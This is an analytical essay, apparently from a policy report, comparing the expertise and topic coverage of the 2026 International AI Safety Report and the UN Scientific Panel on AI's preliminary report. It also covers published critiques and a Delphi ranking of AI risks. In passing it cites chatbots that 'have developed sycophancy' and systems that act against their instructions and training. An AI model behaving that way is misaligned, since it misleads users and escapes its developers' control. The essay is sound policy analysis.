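The writing team changed in the same edition. Only 13 of the 28 people the UK government lists in the 2025 writing group are on the 2026 team. The 15 who left include Deborah Raji, known for auditing facial recognition systems for racial and gender bias, and Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy it takes to train language models. Their specialities match two of the subjects that disappeared. Shayne Longpre, who studies where training data comes from and on what terms developers may use it, also left, as did Hoda Heidari, who now sits on the UN Panel. Counting her and the four with roles in the 2026 edition, five people have worked for both bodies.

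The changes in the Report's contributors were too mixed to show that it gave social harms less attention because it lost its experts on them. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of a well-known overview of catastrophic AI risks, also left. Three of the 15 who left (Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South) came back as informal reviewers. The 20 newcomers include several people from organisations that work on severe risks, but also Shalaleh Rismani and Usman Gohar, who have published on the social harms and the fairness of algorithms.

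When Raji and Strubell left, the team lost someone who knew the research on bias and someone who knew the research on energy use. A count by field would show only the loss of two computer scientists, since both worked in computing at their universities. But the senior advisers became slightly more varied as the scope narrowed. Using the 2026 coding for both years, 24 of the 32 advisers in 2025 worked in computing (75%), compared with 17 of 24 in 2026 (71%). The lawyers, the political scientist and the sociologist all stayed. The only adviser from outside computing who left was Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, an economist at the International Monetary Fund.

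Several explanations fit these facts equally well:

- Bengio may have narrowed the scope first, in which case he had no reason to invite someone to write about energy use.
- Writers with those interests may have left first, perhaps because they were busy, so that fewer people argued for keeping their subjects.
- A single decision to concentrate on the frontier may have produced both changes.

The published record does not show whether the scope or the writers changed first. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation" but does not say whom he consulted or what they advised. Invitation dates, a list of people who declined and the consultation responses would help. Even then, there would be only one change of edition to study, and both the scope and the writers changed in it.

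The sections on labour markets and human autonomy give conflicting hints about whether the choice of experts affects how much space a risk gets. The labour markets section shrank from nine pages to five, even though Sam Manning, who studies labour markets, wrote for both editions and the economist Daron Acemoglu advised on both. Human autonomy first got a section in 2026, when Carina Prunkl, a philosopher who had already published on AI and human autonomy, became a lead writer. She seems to have brought the subject with her, but companion chatbots had also become much more popular during 2025. The section spends a good deal of its space on them, so it might have been added without her.

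### The UN Panel's mandate as a rival explanation

The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 18 pages of findings by domain, from page 27 to page 44. Its contents page divides them like this:

| Domain | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | 22% |
| Security, systems and environment | 3 | 17% |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | 17% |
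| Management, governance and reliability | 3 | 17% |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | 11% |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 | 11% |
| Economic implications | 1 | 6% |

Page counts taken from the contents page slightly understate the space given to economics, and half a page matters when the sections are this short. The economics section ends on the page where the security section begins, so economics has about a page and a half and security about two and a half.

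The table also includes sections on AI science, beneficial uses and governance, which the Report would put outside its risk chapter. Leaving them out gives a closer comparison and reduces the total to nine pages. Rights and culture have five of these (56%), security and the environment together have about two and a half (28%), and economics has about one and a half (17%). On this basis, the UN Panel gives economics a larger share than the Report gives labour markets. It also gives more than half the space to subjects that the Report's risk chapter barely covers or combines with another subject in one section.

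Discipline does not easily explain this difference. About 78% of the UN Panel's members work in computing, compared with 71% of the Report's senior advisers. If computer scientists steered reports towards technical risks, the Panel's report should focus on those risks at least as much as the Report does, but it focuses on them much less.

The two bodies' different tasks explain more than their members' fields do. The Report is about safety, while the UN Panel also has to cover opportunities and wider impacts. The seven topics that the UN General Assembly listed for the Global Dialogue each have an obvious counterpart in the preliminary report. The item on capacity gaps corresponds to a section on the "AI divide" between countries. The item on "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" corresponds to at least three domains, including a long passage on languages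 that AI systems handle badly. Open-source software has a page to itself, even though the report is short. Members who wanted to be useful to the Dialogue would probably have written something similar whatever their fields.

Child safety is an exception. It is not one of the seven topics, yet the members put it in the title of a domain and discuss it again in a section on human rights. The Panel includes Sonia Livingstone, and the report cites her work on assessing how technology affects children's rights. The subject might have come up without her, since the UN has cared about children's rights for decades, but her membership plausibly made a difference.

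Smaller examples of members' own work appear throughout the reference list. The health section cites a study by Bilal Mateen, the Panel's doctor, of a clinical AI tool in Kenya. The figure of 1,000 languages that are ready for AI but lack it comes from a paper Anna Korhonen co-wrote, and a passage on persuasion cites research by Rita Orji. A full page explains why fluent text is easier for language models to produce than truthful text, using a diagram from an article by Bernhard Schölkopf and a colleague. That page takes up about two thirds of the space given to all of economics. Members naturally cite the literature they know best. None of the 18 sources first cited in the economics section is by a Panel member.

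The UN Panel's mandate and membership both make extensive coverage of biological weapons less likely. The 2026 Report has seven pages on biological and chemical risks, while the UN Panel's members give the subject little more than a short entry in their list of evidence gaps. They explain that the ban on military subjects also excludes chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". However, that entry is about non-state actors, which they evidently consider part of their job. The mandate therefore accounts for some of the limited coverage, but the Panel also has no specialist in biological weapons, and the text doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

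The preliminary report does not give loss of control a separate domain. The topic comes first in a section on AI agents and recurs in the sections on security and governance. Yet on its release page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, which is close to the worry behind loss of control. The prominence of that warning may reflect the views of Bengio or other members more than the page counts do.

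### Labour markets in both reports

Labour markets are the best subject for a direct comparison, because both bodies cover them and they clearly belong to economics. Bengio and colleagues give them five pages and cite about 50 sources not cited earlier in their report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers jobs, growth, inequality and market power together in a page and a half, with about 20 sources, and returns briefly to jobs in two other places. Both groups use some of the same research, including the International Monetary Fund's work on how many jobs AI might affect and studies of Danish workers by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard.

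They describe the early evidence differently. Bengio and colleagues begin with two national studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. They then turn to narrower groups, where effects do appear:

- Writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT came out, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%.
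- Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.
- In the United States, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell for younger workers and held steady or rose for older ones.
- British firms with high exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

They also explain why AI's overall effect on jobs is hard to predict. If AI takes over the expert parts of a job, more people can do it, so employment may grow while wages fall. Automating the simple parts raises the skill the job requires, so wages may rise while fewer people do it.

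The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mainly contrasts the United States with Denmark. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while effects in Danish data were near zero. The panel calls this evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments. That may be true, but the comparison is weak support because the American figure covers one age group and the Danish one, as the panel describes it, covers workers generally. The national studies in the 2026 Report found no effect in either country, so the clearest contrast in that report is between junior and senior workers.

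The Panel's economics contains other slips. According to the section, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives "over 60%" and the year 1945, and does not mention the United States. The members also compare forecasts of total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital). They describe a median forecast of about 1.2% a year as AI's contribution, but their own footnote gives 1.2% as the growth of productivity as a whole, which has many causes besides AI. The figure appears near a conservative estimate of under 1% over ten years, and a reader could easily miss that one is a yearly rate and the other a ten-year total.

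A second or third economist or an outside reviewer might have caught these problems, and so might the same writers with an extra month. The Report had Manning on its writing team and several economists among its reviewers, but it also had more than three times as much space, and careful distinctions take space. The comparison is consistent with the idea that a shortage of economists weakens the economics, although it can't separate that effect from those of haste and brevity.

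The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers disagreement among economists rather well, and gives figures for the competing forecasts. Acemoglu's conservative headline forecast is a productivity gain of no more than 0.71% in ten years. Intermediate forecasts have the economy 5% to 7% larger over the same period. In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's full-automation scenario, output rises about tenfold while wages collapse, and workers' share of income falls from around 60% towards zero once machines do about 80% of tasks. The panel also cites a survey in which most of the disagreement between experts remained even when they assumed the same progress in AI. Their dispute was over how labour markets would absorb the technology.

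Bengio and colleagues report a similar division with fewer numbers and more explanation. Some economists expect modest effects, and others expect much lower wages and employment if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. They give more weight than the survey to what AI will be able to do, the question on which machine learning researchers have most to offer, and less to economic adjustment. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but they would give a minister different ideas about which experts to ask next.

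Both groups admit that they cannot say how AI will affect jobs overall, but they differ over what is missing. For Bengio and colleagues, the main problem is measurement. Researchers seldom know who uses AI at work, so they estimate which jobs it could affect instead, and few have studied the new jobs that AI creates. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns that some companies blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons, but it is more worried about where the data come from. Most studies look at rich countries, large firms and formal employment, and the panel's members warn that policy based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Bengio and colleagues discuss poorer countries, including the risk that AI will reduce the work that rich countries send abroad, but the country-specific employment studies they describe come from the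 United States, Denmark and Britain.

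## The published criticisms and the replies to them

Critics responded about a week after the UN Panel's preliminary report came out, and Tech Policy Press had published three critical articles by 21 July 2026. The writers objected to the members' priorities, their definition of AI and the idea that their work is purely scientific. They mentioned the Panel's membership only as a possible explanation, and none complained outright that it has too many computer scientists. Direct criticism of the Report's disciplinary balance is scarce. One response criticizes the first edition by name, and most of the others are about AI safety research in general.

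### The UN Panel's priorities

Tucker and colleagues, who work at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab in Sweden, base their argument on three premises. First, the Panel's members emphasize frontier AI and catastrophic risk and say much less about the more dispersed harms of existing systems. Second, this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members. Third, the members have not explained how they chose and ranked their topics, so the emphasis could come from who is on the Panel. The critics say they don't doubt anybody's integrity, and they don't claim to have shown that the Panel's membership caused the emphasis.

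The third premise is the strongest of the three. The first is about half right. Human rights, culture and child safety take up more than half of the pages on risks, but the Panel's release led with the warning that safeguards can't keep pace. The second is true of Bengio but proves less than it seems to. Maria Ressa is just as prominent, and her subject, information and democracy, also gets a good deal of space. On a panel of 40, almost any emphasis would match some member's research.

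A defender could answer that mistakes about catastrophic risks would do the most harm, so a panel with any mix of fields might put those risks first. That is a reasonable argument, but the members would have to make it before anyone could dispute it. The members could also cite lack of time, since the UN release (2026) describes the document as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027. Lack of time explains thin sections better than it explains the absence of a page on method.

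Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies. They ask the Panel to publish how it selects priorities, weighs evidence and handles disagreement, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views. They also want it to publish meeting summaries, the evidence that outsiders submitted and the members' responses to expert feedback. They want members who disagree to set out the competing positions and use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is for each. The Panel could adopt these three remedies by itself, but the other two depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. One is a standing committee on conflicts of interest, which would also attend to balance in author teams. The other is pooled funding, along with a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

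Only the phrase about author teams concerns who does the work, and none of the listed remedies would add an economist or a lawyer. The remedies would still help to answer the question about discipline, especially if the Panel also published the topics that each member ranked highest before discussions began. Anyone could then check whether the 31 members from computing fields ranked topics differently from the other nine. The check would be crude with so few people, and members might rank more cautiously if they knew the results would be public.

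One of the Umeå complaints does seem to reflect a gap in expertise. The critics write that the Panel concentrates on the inadequacy of largely untested governance frameworks and neglects instruments already in operation, including the EU AI Act, a Council of Europe convention and China's binding rules on algorithms. More lawyers might have changed that, but the Panel's one lawyer, Andrei Neznamov, works on AI regulation, so the other members could have consulted him.

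McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that decisions about what counts as a risk or an opportunity always reflect political assumptions, which is a reason to doubt that a better method would settle the matter. For example, the Panel's members warn that a few firms in a few countries control the inputs to AI, yet they want private investment to help AI spread quickly, which could make countries more dependent on those firms.

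A political economist on the Panel might have pressed this point. However, McNeil has also traced the UN's statements on AI since 2019 and found that the UN consistently treated worldwide adoption as necessary and inevitable. The Panel did not exist for most of that time. If he is right, the UN's long-standing approach explains this part of the report better than the members' fields do.

### A definition of AI without its developers

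In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares four official definitions of AI and finds that references to the people who build it gradually disappear.

| Definition | Wording about the people who build AI |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Has both "human-defined objectives" and systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Drops both phrases and allows "explicit or implicit" objectives |
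| EU AI Act, 2024 | Restores "designed to operate" but not "human-defined" |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Drops "designed" again, leaves out objectives and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" |

Salvaggio thinks this matters because governments will copy the Panel's framing into policy, particularly in countries with little AI research of their own. He finds the same habit elsewhere in the report, where the members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter users. He would rather say that companies trained the chatbots on human feedback, which strengthened the tendency, and then released them. The members also write almost nothing about the workers who label training data. He attributes the framing partly to Bengio's concern with systems that act in ways their designers don't anticipate.

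Whether this is a disciplinary blind spot depends a lot on the word "learn". Machine learning researchers use it as a technical term for adjusting a model until its outputs fit the data better, and they seldom take it as a claim about minds. Most of the Panel could have read the definition without noticing anything odd, while a historian or a media scholar might have asked who does the adjusting.

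But computer science has a better definition than the one the Panel used. In Tom Mitchell's well-known textbook definition, a program learns from experience if its performance at some task improves, by some measure. The Panel's definition includes experience but omits the task and the measure, which somebody has to choose. Using Mitchell's definition would have met part of the objection. The OECD also dropped "human-defined" in its 2023 revision, before the Panel existed. Governments adopt the OECD's recommendations, so that cut can't be blamed on a panel of machine learning researchers.

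Salvaggio also overstates his case in places. He writes that models did not learn to lie, and that developers prompted them with language that allowed it. But developers often get behaviour they did not want. Bengio told a session at India's AI Impact Summit in February that some systems act against their instructions and training, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), a transcript of the session. A definition that traced every output to somebody's decision would hide the difference between what developers intend and what their systems do, which is much of what research on loss of control is about. Salvaggio's point about responsibility still holds, because a company can be responsible for a product it doesn't fully control. In many countries, the maker of a defective product can be liable without having intended the defect.

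The closest thing to a reply from inside the Panel came before the criticism. In April, Mennatallah El-Assady, the Panel's visualisation researcher, told UN News (2026) that the members were not treating AI only as "a mathematical or algorithmic field" and wanted to keep humans central to decisions. In the same interview, also published by UNRIC as *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, she called for models that incorporate more cultures and languages. The preliminary report has a long passage on languages, so the members acted on at least some of this.

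However, the humans El-Assady was talking about are mainly users, who have to work out when to rely on a machine, while Salvaggio means the developers, data workers and executives. Human-computer interaction is largely the study of users, so the Panel's hybrid researchers don't necessarily fill the gap he describes.

### The sociotechnical argument

Both criticisms draw on the older argument that nobody can judge how safe an AI system is by studying the system alone. Its proponents call their approach sociotechnical, meaning that they study a technology together with the people and institutions that build and use it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who advises the Report, made this case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and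 that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

This was not a case for replacing the engineers, though the word "only" makes it sound like one. According to Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar said at a workshop he helped to organise that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

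Shannon Vallor, a professor of AI ethics, and Ewa Luger, a professor of human-data interaction, argue in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* that a narrow group of technical experts will miss things that matter for safety. In one of their examples, car designers developed seatbelts and crash test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. In another, the makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, did not ensure that they were accurate on darker skin, so during the Covid pandemic the devices often failed to detect dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin.

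The examples support a slightly different conclusion, though. The car designers needed to know more about women's bodies and the oximeter makers needed to test on more kinds of patients, but neither needed a sociologist for that. They were also designing products, whereas a panel reviews other people's research. A panel of engineers could find the studies on oximeters and skin colour as easily as anyone else, if one of them thought to look. The argument therefore also has to assume that people tend to look where their own field has taught them to. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it.

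Vallor and Luger's questions about values are better founded. The summit's organisers wanted to prevent "significant harm" and keep AI in line with "our values and intentions", and technical training doesn't teach anyone which harms are significant or whose values count. Philosophers have no special authority to decide these things for everybody either, but they are more likely to notice when someone has decided them.

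The essay criticised the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, whose advisory board drew on AI research and national security. The Taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which helps to run the Report's secretariat. The essay is therefore relevant to the Report, but it came out before the Report had any writers, so it isn't a judgement of their work.

### Criticism of the Report by name

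The most direct criticism is Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a policy brief from Delft University of Technology published a week after the first edition. Dobbe argues from system safety, a branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, distinct from the reliability of its parts. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help somebody persecute a minority. Weather models are sometimes wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

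By this standard, Dobbe finds the Report's definitions too narrow. The glossary defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and its entry for "system" includes the model and the user interface but not the user. In Dobbe's view, the writers therefore concentrate on making models behave reliably, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe also complains that they list risks without considering how complete the list is or explaining how they negotiated it. This is close to the Umeå complaint about the UN Panel, made 17 months earlier.

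Dobbe blames the technical framing on the dominance of software engineers and computer scientists in AI development as a whole. He doesn't count the Report's contributors by field. The expertise he finds missing is a kind of engineering, so a panel that followed his advice might look no more diverse in a head count. John McDermid, the software safety specialist among the Report's 2026 advisers, falls in the same group as the machine learning researchers in such a count.

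Dobbe acknowledges a partial answer to his criticism. The first edition recommended system safety approaches, although not in its executive summary, and was frank about the limits of technical fixes. The second edition also brought in people who share his view. Dobbe, Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon wrote a paper together in 2024 on analysing the hazards of AI systems, and the 2026 Report lists Rismani as a core writer and Dobbe and Moon as informal reviewers. There is no public evidence that the brief led to the invitations. The second edition still has separate sections for technical safeguards and societal resilience, the kind of division Dobbe objected to.

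The two disagreements that nominees recorded in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* were milder, and both came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. Seoighe found the tone too negative and asked that future editions assess effects on education, democracy and the information ecosystem from a sociotechnical as well as a technical perspective. Seoighe also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The 2026 edition has a section on influence and manipulation, but none on education or human rights.

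Nelson, who had helped to write the best-known attack on a narrow technical agenda, defended the Report at the Indian summit. She called it a new democratic institution whose methods came partly from the culture of computer science. She said she stayed involved because Bengio's team paid attention to a broad set of risks, and she pointed to the chapter's systemic risks, such as job losses and the loss of human autonomy. She argued that risks compound, so a society facing all of them at once could lose its cohesion even if no single one was catastrophic. For that reason, she said, a medical misdiagnosis by AI mattered in some ways as much as a biological threat.

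Nelson's support should count for something, but she gave it in a friendly setting. The moderator was another senior adviser, and the Chair and the head of the AI Security Institute were on the stage. Nobody asked her about the subjects the new edition had just dropped, such as bias and privacy. Likely critics are often recruited to work on the Report, which may help explain why there is so little criticism of it. Nelson, Dobbe and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all contributed to the second edition. People who can send comments on a draft have less reason to publish them, and perhaps some reason to be polite.

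### Whether the panels need mostly computer scientists

The obvious reply to all these critics is that a panel can't assess advanced AI without people who understand it. Vallor and Luger agree that governments need a great deal of technical expertise. At the session that Digital Watch transcribed, Bengio said that AI systems have "jagged" abilities. The same system can be dangerous in one area and weak in another, so assessors have to examine each ability separately. Adam Beaumont, the director of the AI Security Institute, pointed out that test results change with the amount of computing a model uses to produce an answer, so two evaluations of one model can disagree. Someone who didn't know this could badly misread the scores.

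This supports having several such people on a panel, but not necessarily 31 out of 40. Interpreting test scores also takes skills from other fields. Salvaggio complains that the UN Panel's members treat benchmark scores as evidence of general ability, and quotes Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who remark that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Psychologists and education researchers have long studied whether tests measure what their makers intend, and the Panel has nobody from education. Participants at a meeting described in the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) also wanted social scientists involved in evaluating models.

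According to Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), Yannis Ioannidis, president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, distinguishes the safety of AI from the safety of its use and sees no social issue in the first. If that is right, a technical panel could assess the systems and leave their uses to others. But fraud, persuasion and job losses are effects of use, and the Report covers all three. Dobbe would reject the distinction, because he thinks a model has no safety to assess until somebody uses it.

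Virginia Dignum, one of the Umeå critics, opened the same session by saying that AI systems do harm because of the institutions, economies and politics around them, not only because of flaws in the models. Dignum is a professor of responsible AI and co-chairs the ACM's technology policy council, so a count by field would probably put her in computing, along with most of the panel she criticises. Her example shows that people who work in computing can also make the sociotechnical argument.

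Another reply, which Bengio gave at the summit, is that everyone is biased, himself included, so scientists need a group of people who can catch each other making claims they couldn't defend. This is a good safeguard against false statements, but it works less well against a bias that the whole group shares. It hardly protects against omissions, because people checking each sentence for accuracy have no particular reason to notice that a subject is missing.

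Defenders can also point out that machine learning researchers disagree sharply among themselves, which is true and probably the best reply to anyone who sees computer scientists as a bloc. But researchers who disagree on one question can still share assumptions about another. Salvaggio argues that those who fear AI and those who promote it both focus on the system itself, which crowds out the question of who shapes it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, are an exception, but neither is on the UN Panel.

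Readers gain more from such disagreement when more of it is published. The UN Panel's members don't say who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel should present these disputes prominently.

The other two replies are weaker. The first is that Bengio's team was open about narrowing the Report's scope. That answers a charge of concealment, but an open choice can still reflect the interests of the people who made it. The second is that other fields enter the reports through reviewers and cited research. But the writers decide how to use both, and the UN Panel made slips in its economics despite citing economists.

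### Employer, region and community

António Guterres told the UN Panel that no country, company or field of research could see the full picture alone, according to Digital Watch's *UN warns of urgency in shaping responsible AI governance*. Critics often mix up the limits of countries, companies and fields, although each has a different remedy.

Oweke's count of four members at US technology firms concerns their employers, not their disciplines. A lawyer at one of these firms would have much the same conflict of interest as an engineer there, so declarations of interest and rules about when members must step aside would help, but recruiting from more disciplines would not. Governments disagreed about how independent the Panel should be from them, but they widely agreed that it should be independent from the technology industry.

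Employer and discipline are still hard to separate completely, because industry pays for so much computing research. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who say "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can contain. If so, even a panel of university professors with no company ties would be summarizing a literature that companies had helped to shape. Tucker and colleagues raise a similar problem with the UN Panel. Its members warn that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but the members themselves rely heavily on evidence from developers for their claims about what AI can do.

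Kherroubi Garcia examined the Panel's regional balance by comparing members' nationalities with where they work. Eight members are from Africa by nationality and three by workplace, while the count for the United States rises from two to nine. More than half of the Panel works in Europe or North America. The UN's limits on nationality and affiliation don't cover where members live.

Where people live can change which risks they put first, even if they have the same training. At the Indian summit, Josephine Teo, a minister in Singapore, wanted cooperation in Southeast Asia to start with dangers people already face, such as cyberattacks and harmful AI-generated images, which upset nearly every policymaker she met. She warned that her counterparts would lose interest if the discussion seemed too theoretical. With only 40 seats, disciplinary and regional balance can also conflict. For example,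 replacing a computer scientist in Nairobi with a sociologist in Boston would add a discipline but remove a region.

Some critics of AI safety object to a community rather than to a discipline, an employer or a region. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, describes a network of people concerned about existential risk. Many of them draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The network sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

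*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes a worry about monoculture from this study and proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) is harsher, describing the community as insular and, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, linking its ideas to eugenics. That history may explain why some people distrust the community, but a claim about biological weapons or loss of control is no less likely to be true because of who first raised it.

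The distinction matters most for the Report, because many of its writers work for organisations that specialise in severe risks. University computer scientists and the AI safety community have not always got on. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on alignment, which aims to make AI act in line with human values, as "very fringe". The article describes a field with its own funders, forums and training programmes, largely outside universities. One of those funders, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

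People who think this community has too much influence over the Report might want more ordinary computer science professors on the writing team, while those who think computer science has too much influence would want fewer.

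## How experts from different fields rate AI risks

A panel's mix of fields can change its reports only if people from different fields judge the risks differently. Critics of both panels tend to assume they do, but there is little evidence either way. One of the few studies to rank a long list of AI risks does not report its experts' academic fields. Surveys that compare fields ask mostly about the pace of AI progress and its economic effects, and economists, computer scientists and policy specialists usually give similar answers. Groups of experts differ more on extreme scenarios and the chance of disaster.

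### A ranking of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. From the second round on, the experts could see how the group's ratings were spread and read the reasons others had given.

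The 24 risks come from a catalogue that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals or values) and even the welfare of AI systems themselves. The experts estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030 on a five-level scale, which covers ten areas of harm. Three of the ten look like this:

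| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
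| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Experts spread 100 percentage points across five severity levels. For example, an expert could put 10 points on negligible, 10 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic, which gives an expected severity of 3.4. They did this once for a future in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and once for a future in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

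If nothing changes, the five most severe risks are these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

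These percentages are less dire than they look, because the definition of "catastrophic" includes a loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. For example, an economist thinking of a very expensive wave of cybercrime and a biologist thinking of an engineered pandemic could both put 20% on "catastrophic".

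The experts ranked AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies as most responsible for dealing with the risks, and the public and AI users as most exposed to them. They disagreed most about severity at the catastrophic end of the scale, especially for risks with no track record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

The ranking only partly matches the contents of the 2026 Report. Weapons and cyberattacks are prominent in both. Environmental harm and power centralization have no section in the Report's risk chapter, though both stayed above 10% even with precautions. Loss of control takes up more pages in the Report than any other risk, but misalignment, the closest item in the Delphi study, is outside the study's top five. The dangerous capabilities category also includes misaligned systems, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears from the labels.

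### Why overreliance ranks 8th and 20th

Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so each severity score comes from a different group of people. While 163 people claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, only 34 did in environmental harm. The 12% for environmental harm may partly reflect specialists' tendency to worry about the dangers they study.

Everyone also chose the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks was chosen most often (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

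The rankings by concern and by severity are mostly similar at the top, but overreliance ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Overreliance means trusting or depending on AI too much, whether for companionship or in a medical emergency.

The most important explanation for panels is that different people produced the two rankings. Only the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance could rate its severity, but every expert could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may be more salient to them. Nearly every expert has seen someone rely too heavily on a chatbot, but few have seen an AI-designed weapon. If salience explains the difference, the specialists' lower rating is probably the better one.

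But the severity scale may also miss what people worry about. None of its ten areas of harm covers relationships, skills or mental health, which overreliance would damage first. An expert who thinks millions of people will slowly become lonelier and worse at thinking has no obvious level to choose. On this account, the wider group's concern reflects something that the specialists' scores leave out. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about gradual social and economic changes, which are harder to picture on the scale than an attack.

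The ranks also exaggerate the gap. Severity scores cluster around the middle of the scale, and the top five are within 0.05 points of each other, so a small difference in score can move a risk many places.

One could test the first explanation by checking whether the 111 specialists chose overreliance as a top concern less often than everyone else. The data are public, but this check is possible only if the file links each person's two answers. If the specialists chose it just as often, the scale would be the more likely explanation.

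Members of the UN Panel used both procedures. They chose working groups that suited their expertise, as the Delphi experts did for severity, and then all 40 had to reach a consensus on the whole report. The same group of experts could rank risks differently depending on whether specialists or all members set the order.

### Expertise by risk is not academic field

The Delphi study can't show whether computer scientists and social scientists rank risks differently, because its table of participants lists region, type of organisation, gender and expertise by risk, but not academic discipline. Of the 227 people whose type of organisation is listed, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations and nine at frontier AI companies.

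Knowing which risks experts claim expertise in is a poor substitute for knowing their field. A lawyer, a political scientist and a machine learning researcher could each claim to know about "governance failure", and 57% of the experts did. Someone could look up the disciplines of the well over a hundred participants named as co-authors, but these would be hard to match to their answers, which are anonymous.

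The sample also overlaps with the panels it might be used to judge, so the study is partly a survey of the sort of people who already get appointed to them. Its co-authors include Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN Panel, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel.

### Economists beside AI specialists

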